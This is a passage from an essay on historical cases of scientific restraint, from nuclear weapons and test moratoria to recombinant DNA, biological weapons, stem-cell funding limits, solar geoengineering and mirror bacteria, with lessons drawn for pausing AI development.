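Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on any bomb programme. Los Alamos tested its weapon less than seven months later, Germany had already given up trying to build one, and Soviet spies at the laboratory kept sending reports to Moscow. Rotblat also had to keep quiet, so his example couldn't spread. Even his closest colleagues didn't officially know that he had objected, whereas Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached an enormous audience within a day.

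He achieved more later. He moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss arms control. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, an online tribute, credits the conferences with helping to negotiate several arms control agreements. Governments made those agreements, and Pugwash's influence is hard to separate from everything else that affected them. But the conferences gave Rotblat a way to talk to people in the rival programme. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

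His resignation gave him moral authority, but it may not have been necessary for this work. At Pugwash he met Szilard and other former colleagues from the bomb project who had stayed until the end of the war and become worried about its results.

### A petition and a refused paper

Szilard had done more than almost anyone to start the American bomb project, but in 1945 he tried to stop the government from using the bomb. In July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed his petition to President Truman. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

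Szilard sent the petition through official channels, which led to General Groves, who disliked him and considered such protests a threat to the project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves kept the petition until August before sending it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson was still in Europe with Truman. Stimson's assistant stamped the petition secret and filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

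The petition is therefore weak evidence about whether an appeal from scientists could have changed Truman's mind. It is more useful for learning how people should object. Google's employees could publish their complaint about Project Maven, whereas the Chicago scientists had to pass theirs to a man who wanted it to fail. The Chicago scientists had no effect on the rival programme. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee with broad powers.

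Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in public. During the war he had studied how to predict an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. When a scientist working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime paper, he refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947. Wiener (1947) pointed out that the scientist was free to request the paper from the government organisation that owned it.

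Wiener's refusal therefore withheld almost nothing. James Fenwick, a columnist for the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, admired the refusal but called it "of limited utility" (Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*). He added that critics with lower moral standards than Wiener had attacked it successfully because their logic was more consistent. The Soviet missile programme didn't need Wiener's paper, since it had captured German rockets and engineers.

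Wiener didn't believe scientists could suppress a technology. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) warned that if responsible people refused to develop the new machines, the work would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. This is close to Alexander's case for staying at an AI company, but Wiener drew a different conclusion. He thought scientists should make sure the public understood what was coming, and confine their own work to fields as far from war as possible. His position makes sense if a scientist's warnings matter more than his labour, and the wide notice his letter received suggests that in his case they did.

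### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. The committee met for two days at the end of October, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

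Their reasons were partly technical. They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. They also said there was no limit to how powerful it could become. They expected an explosion hundreds of times larger than an atomic bomb's, which would devastate hundreds of square miles and inevitably kill huge numbers of civilians.

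The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviet response. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb, writing that "a super bomb should never be produced." They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that building one first would not deter the Soviets, and that refusing might set an example that limited how destructive wars became.

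Fermi and Rabi also called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they favoured conditional restraint. They proposed that Truman tell the world it was wrong to begin such a programme and invite other countries to pledge not to. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because existing instruments could very probably detect a foreign test. If another country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

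Both groups could recommend restraint because they thought the United States would lose little by it. The same report called for studies of how to produce more nuclear material and for faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the groups were asking the country to give up one weapon while strengthening its other forces.

Truman rejected their advice and announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, could not see how America's example would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. According to people who were there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes.

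The technical doubts soon disappeared. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that clearly could work, and the United States tested it on November 1, 1952. In 1954 the government held hearings on whether to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the questioning, in which he admitted that the majority had opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. He also said that the tone of their report would have been different if they had known in 1949 what they knew in 1951. An objection based on a technology's difficulty is likely to weaken once somebody works out how to build it. Oppenheimer lost his clearance, which must have discouraged other government scientists from giving similar advice.

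### Whether Moscow would have held back

Soviet scientists had already started work on a hydrogen bomb when the committee wrote as if the United States might set off a race. An article in *Physics Today* (1996) describes intelligence reports on a superbomb that reached Moscow in 1945. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the Soviet government ordered the physicist Igor Tamm in June 1948, 16 months before the committee met, to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The project was still small because the atomic bomb had priority.

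Tamm brought in his former student Andrei Sakharov, who had turned down invitations to join the atomic bomb project in 1946 and 1947 because he preferred fundamental research. Sakharov soon proposed a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. Early in 1949 his superiors wanted to send him to the secret weapons centre. According to the website sakharov.space, he couldn't refuse this time because the offer came from Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief. A Soviet physicist who doubted the hydrogen bomb had no safe way to slow his country's work on it, whereas American scientists could advise against building one or decline to take part.

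Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he didn't think American restraint would have worked. In a passage EncycloSearch quotes, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it "either as a clever feint" or as a sign of stupidity. Either way, he thought, they would have pressed on. He respected Oppenheimer but felt American academics had been unfair to Teller, who had pushed for the bomb.

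His opinion deserves a lot of weight, though he was a young physicist in 1949 and didn't take part in Stalin's decisions. It also fits what Soviet scientists were already doing. The majority's hope of leading by example would probably have failed while Stalin was alive.

But the United States could have been safe without persuading Stalin. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that following the committee's advice almost surely would not have led to disaster. The bomb that the Soviets tested in August 1953 was much less powerful than the American one of 1952, and they did not test a comparable design until November 1955. York thought that the American explosion had shown them that a better design existed, so American restraint might have slowed them down, which would be a case of spillover.

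The first American test came 33 months after Truman's decision. By a rough calculation, if the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken another 33 months, it would have had the weapon in May 1956. That is about six months after the Soviet Union, even if the Soviets had moved just as fast without an American example. During those six months, the United States would still have had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons. American leaders would have hated to be behind, but it is hard to see how the Soviets could have used so short an advantage.

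So Sakharov and York can both be right. The Soviets would probably not have matched American restraint, but the United States could probably have held back safely anyway because it had a large stock of atomic bombs. An AI company that stops training may have no comparable protection. Fermi and Rabi's plan would have been the better choice, since it took possible cheating into account and gave the United States a clear signal for when to resume.

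### The halt to nuclear tests

Nine years later the Soviet Union tried unilateral restraint itself. On March 31, 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests up to then, it announced that it would stop testing and appealed to the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume testing if they didn't, a condition similar to the one in Irving's plan for AI companies.

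The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower's science advisers had also begun to argue for limiting tests. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a system to detect nuclear tests was technically feasible. On August 22, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when negotiations on a treaty would begin.

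All three countries hurried to test as much as they could before that date. The Soviets broke their own halt at the end of September and said the West had forced them to. Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout* reports that American experts were certain the Soviets had been preparing the new tests since before the March announcement, because the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full series. Some observers concluded that Moscow had never meant to stop. That is quite possible, but the Soviets had attached a condition to their halt, and the Americans had tested throughout the summer.

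The Soviets tested twice more in early November, after the Americans and the British had stopped. Eisenhower said this relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviets then stopped too. If he had resumed testing at the first violation, as he was entitled to, the halt would have ended within a week. Because he waited, none of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

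No treaty bound the negotiating countries, which disagreed about inspections on Soviet territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet government feared inspections would expose how much it had exaggerated the size of its nuclear forces. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in 1960.

In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would damage the negotiations and start a new round of the arms race. Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviets began testing on September 1 and exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months. Sakharov had helped to design one of them, the most powerful in history. The United States resumed underground tests on September 15 but wasn't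 ready for a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

The Soviets had secretly prepared to resume testing during the halt, so they gained several months over a rival that had trusted it more. Any pause that lets each side prepare for its end carries this risk. But the advantage was temporary, and it didn't end restraint. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

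## Moratoria and renunciations in biology and climate engineering

One of the most successful voluntary halts in modern science began with a phone call about a biology experiment. It succeeded even though dangerous biology is much harder to detect than a nuclear test, because an experiment can fit in a flask and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg and warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg was annoyed at first, but none of the scientists he consulted could rule out the danger, so he postponed the experiment.

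Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed an easy way to combine pieces of DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called *recombinant DNA*, inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA.

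The people who asked for the halt stood to gain most from continuing, and they stopped without waiting for anyone else to promise to stop. Britain's Medical Research Council told its scientists to comply. As far as anyone knows, academic laboratories throughout the world also complied, including some whose staff thought the fears were exaggerated.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the halt. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the restrictions. Most of the others voted to resume nearly all the work under rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the halt would continue for a few of the most dangerous experiments. According to the think tank ORF Middle East,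 the guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

Several things made this easier than slowing AI. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Most depended on the same public funders, so a scientist who ignored the halt risked losing grants as well as friends. Cohen also controlled an essential material, a ring of DNA that carried new genes into bacteria, and he sent it only to people who promised not to use it for dangerous experiments. Finally, the halt lasted only seven months, so it delayed biologists' work much less than an indefinite ban would have.

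Biologists found the rules harder to keep once there was money to be made. *Invisible Frontiers*, Stephen Hall's history of the race to produce human insulin in bacteria, describes how a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier in 1977 before the NIH had approved it, then destroyed the results and started again. A Harvard team flew to a military laboratory in England because its experiment required the highest level of containment. The new company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the rules didn't cover, and won the race in 1978. The rules therefore helped decide who won, but they probably didn't delay insulin by much. The NIH began to relax them around the same time, as experiments showed little sign of danger.

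### The renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Scientists had helped bring about the decision. Thousands had signed a petition against chemical and biological weapons, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had made the case to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser.

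Nixon's officials also had military reasons to give up germ weapons, which act slowly and spread unpredictably. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons hardly needed them, but a poorer enemy might, because they are cheap. The United States therefore had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing them. Nixon's decision didn't depend on what the Soviet Union did. He relied on the nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack, much as Oppenheimer's committee had wanted to rely on atomic bombs instead of building the hydrogen bomb.

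The renunciation led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. American officials accepted this partly because they thought the weapons were of so little use that cheating wouldn't matter much.

In the early 1970s the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce much better biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, a kind of experiment that Berg's group had asked everyone to postpone.

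Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Nixon had turned part of the main American weapons laboratory into a cancer research centre, but the United States could still have kept a secret laboratory elsewhere. American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories about a continuing secret programme.

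Many Americans made the opposite mistake, and for years neither side had a way to check its beliefs about the other. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson was among the experts who found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led the team that disproved it.

The American renunciation did not restrain the Soviet Union, its main rival. It probably didn't cause the Soviet expansion either, since the Soviets had worked on such weapons for decades and were responding to advances in biology. Alibek's account suggests that they would have acted much the same if the United States had kept its weapons, because they believed it had. The United States lost little by stopping, and it gained a treaty that most countries seem to have followed. The treaty also gave Britain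 and the United States grounds to demand that Moscow end its programme when defectors exposed it.

### Limits on stem-cell funding

There are better numbers on the American limits on embryonic stem cell research. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but in 2001 scientists could obtain them only by destroying human embryos. That August, President Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing cell lines but not on new ones. Private companies and states could still fund any research they chose. This restraint was very different from Berg's, because the government was acting on a moral objection that most scientists in the field didn't share.

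In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured what happened next by counting citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy. They used these citations to estimate how much research was building on the papers, and compared citations from authors in the United States with those from authors elsewhere.

American science might have been losing ground to other countries anyway, so they needed a comparison field. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which also had a breakthrough in 1998 and which the policy did not cover. If the American share of stem-cell research fell by more than the American share of RNA interference research, the extra fall was probably due to the policy or to the uncertainty that came before it.

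| Period | American output compared with what the control field predicted |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002 to 2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004 to 2007 | 29% lower |

The shortfall was about 35 to 40% over the whole period. It was largest in 2003, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American output from what they would have expected.

Before the policy, US authors had produced about as many of these papers as authors elsewhere. If other countries carried on as before, a 59% American shortfall would have cut the world's output by about 30% in 2002 and 2003. This rough estimate would be too high if foreign scientists sped up to fill the gap. Furman and colleagues found no significant rise in stem-cell research worldwide relative to RNA interference.

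Recovery depended on access to other funding. At the top 25 American universities, output fell by about a third on average but recovered almost completely. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and kept its work physically separate from anything with federal funding. By 2006 the institute had attracted about $50 million from donors. American researchers also worked with foreign colleagues, and these joint papers fell below the expected level only in 2001.

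Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded instead, in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that the United States had contributed 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference.

The two results can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 papers came out in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so even a severe shortfall in those years would barely change the total. The policy seems to have slowed American researchers for a few years while the field was small, and they had largely caught up by the time it was big. Vakili and colleagues also cite evidence that the United States lost ground in making new cell lines, the work the policy targeted.

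Their figures for other countries suggest that a stricter policy would have done more. Countries that restricted the research itself, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible rules produced 37% of the former and 54% of the latter. Restrictions therefore reduced research in the countries that imposed them, and other countries made up much or all of the difference. Some did so deliberately. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them a chance to get ahead in regenerative medicine.

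President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. By then scientists had a partial substitute. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his team and an American one did the same with human cells. The moral objection to using embryos was one of Yamanaka's motives, so in the long run the dispute may have changed how scientists obtained such cells more than when they did.

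### Harvard's balloon and the companies

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two, because the particles they put into the stratosphere reflect sunlight. Some scientists want to know whether people could do this deliberately. In the 2010s a Harvard group planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust at 20 kilometres and then measure how the particles behaved. The dust would have had no effect on the climate. Critics worried more that the research would lead to full-scale use, which might damage the ozone layer, change rainfall or give governments an excuse to go on burning fossil fuels.

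The group never released any dust. In 2021 it wanted to test the balloon without particles in northern Sweden, but environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. The Harvard researchers gave up the project in March 2024. Members of the project's independent advisory committee later stressed the importance of talking to local people before an experiment, according to *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* (2024).

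The objectors won because the experiment needed a launch site, and the site's owner was sensitive to public opinion. A small company called Make Sunsets didn't need a site owner's permission. In 2022 one of its founders released balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, with no advisory committee and no instruments to see what happened. Mexico said it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States, where it sells "cooling credits". Stardust, a more serious company founded in 2023 by scientists from Israel, said in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles. Governments haven't all held back either. In 2025 Britain's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for studies that include small outdoor experiments.

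Make Sunsets was already launching balloons, and Stardust already existed, before Harvard cancelled SCoPEx, so the cancellation didn't create either of them. Even so, this looks like the outcome Alexander fears, in which careful people withdraw and less careful ones carry on. But the amounts released so far are tiny compared with the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree. The clearer loss is the measurements the Harvard group meant to publish, which both critics and supporters of the technology could have used.

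### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. In principle, somebody could build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. It would work as well as its natural counterpart, but the molecules that other organisms use to recognise and destroy bacteria wouldn't fit it.

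For years scientists treated building mirror cells as an interesting challenge, and few people worried. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build them, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church initially told *WIRED* in 2010 that mirror germs couldn't infect us.

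In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that the bacteria could get through the skin or gut as ordinary bacteria do, then multiply because the immune system would largely fail to detect them. Viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread like an invasive species. The group included people who had hoped to build such bacteria, and most members were sceptical of the danger at first.

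"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (Science, 2024) recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerges. It included organisms with built-in safeguards, because someone else could easily remove the safeguards once the organism existed. It asked funders to refuse to pay for such work. It also opposed making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical components of mirror DNA. But it supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, since drugs made from them could last longer in the body.

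Evans (2025) calls it remarkable that influential scientists sought a ban within their own field. The request also came unusually early, when Adamala and colleagues thought the technology was at least a decade away. They saw few benefits in the organisms themselves, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. Scientists who gave up the goal had no product or company to lose.

The halt has held so far. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that, as of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism. Several American funders have said they won't support such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Some of the researchers who issued the warning had already abandoned the goal, so it is hard to say how many projects the warning stopped.

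Governments have been slower to make promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing agreement among scientists but thought policy commitments would take more work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland early in 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't declared a moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life, which he considered a simple request.

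It is harder to agree on where the dangerous research begins. A *ribosome* is the structure in a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would be a big step towards a mirror cell, but it would also be a cheap way to manufacture mirror drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made one but could accept it if its makers never put it in a cell. At a debate in 2026, Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules against every possible danger (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). Narrow rules are easier to agree on, but they would let people take most of the steps towards a mirror cell. Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests that the last step would then get cheaper every year.

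The danger is still uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that they could evade the immune system is weaker. Fady wants laboratories to test for immune evasion with mirror molecules, without building anything alive. Reassuring results would weaken, perhaps rightly, the shared fear that sustains the halt.

If the fear of mirror life is justified, a single violation could be disastrous. Scientists had agreed by 2015 that it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into babies, at least until they knew it was safe. He Jiankui did it anyway in China in 2018. He went to prison, and three children were born with edited genes, but the damage stopped there. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* points out that most dangerous technologies have further layers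 of protection when somebody breaks the rules. There might be none against an escaped mirror bacterium. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November on a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help warn people but wouldn't stop it from spreading.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

All of these cases are fairly well known, and fame is a poor basis for choosing a sample. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous weapons better than weapons that nobody built. He lists radioactive dust weapons, a nuclear bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and nuclear-powered aircraft. In another post, he counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed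 checking.

The obscure cases make restraint look more common, but not necessarily more virtuous. Governments dropped many of these projects because they cost too much, they duplicated something else or their backers lost a bureaucratic fight. For centuries investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of Maas's explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol ones, but poor batteries probably mattered more.

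Like a list of simultaneous discoveries, a list of abandoned technologies can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts that failed. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Maas counts 31 to 38 countries that considered or began a programme, and ten have built a bomb, so roughly 70% stopped short, although several of those had an ally's nuclear weapons to protect them.

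AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Nixon's decision fails this test because his advisers thought germ weapons were nearly useless. Mirror bacteria probably fail it too, because the people who gave them up expected few benefits and would share the danger. The recombinant DNA halt and the stem-cell limits come closer to passing, but the halt lasted seven months, and American scientists and foreign countries found ways around the limits.

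Maas thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to build and earns nothing along the way, when one institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. Public dislike of AI has grown a good deal since he wrote that in 2022, but AI companies still earn money from every step of development.

The table compares this section's cases on four features. The entries are rough judgments, and five cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

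| Case | Capable projects | Ease of checking | Profit at stake | Shared fear of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few laboratories, mostly with public funding | Fair, because scientists published their work and applied for grants | Little at first, a great deal within a few years | Strong enough for a short halt, then disputed |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | A few states with large programmes, more that could start one | Very poor | No commercial profit, and disputed military value | Weak, since Soviet leaders wanted the weapons |
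| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Laboratories in dozens of countries | Good for federal grants, which were all that the policy limited | Possibly large medical markets | Almost none among the scientists, because the objection was moral |
| Reflecting sunlight, 2021 to 2024 | A few research groups, and any company that can launch a balloon | Poor for small tests, good for a programme large enough to cool the Earth | Small so far, though investors expect more | Divided |
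| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | None yet, and few groups that could try | Fair for grants and purchases, poor for a secret laboratory | Little for the organisms, more for mirror molecules | Strong among the experts who have studied them |
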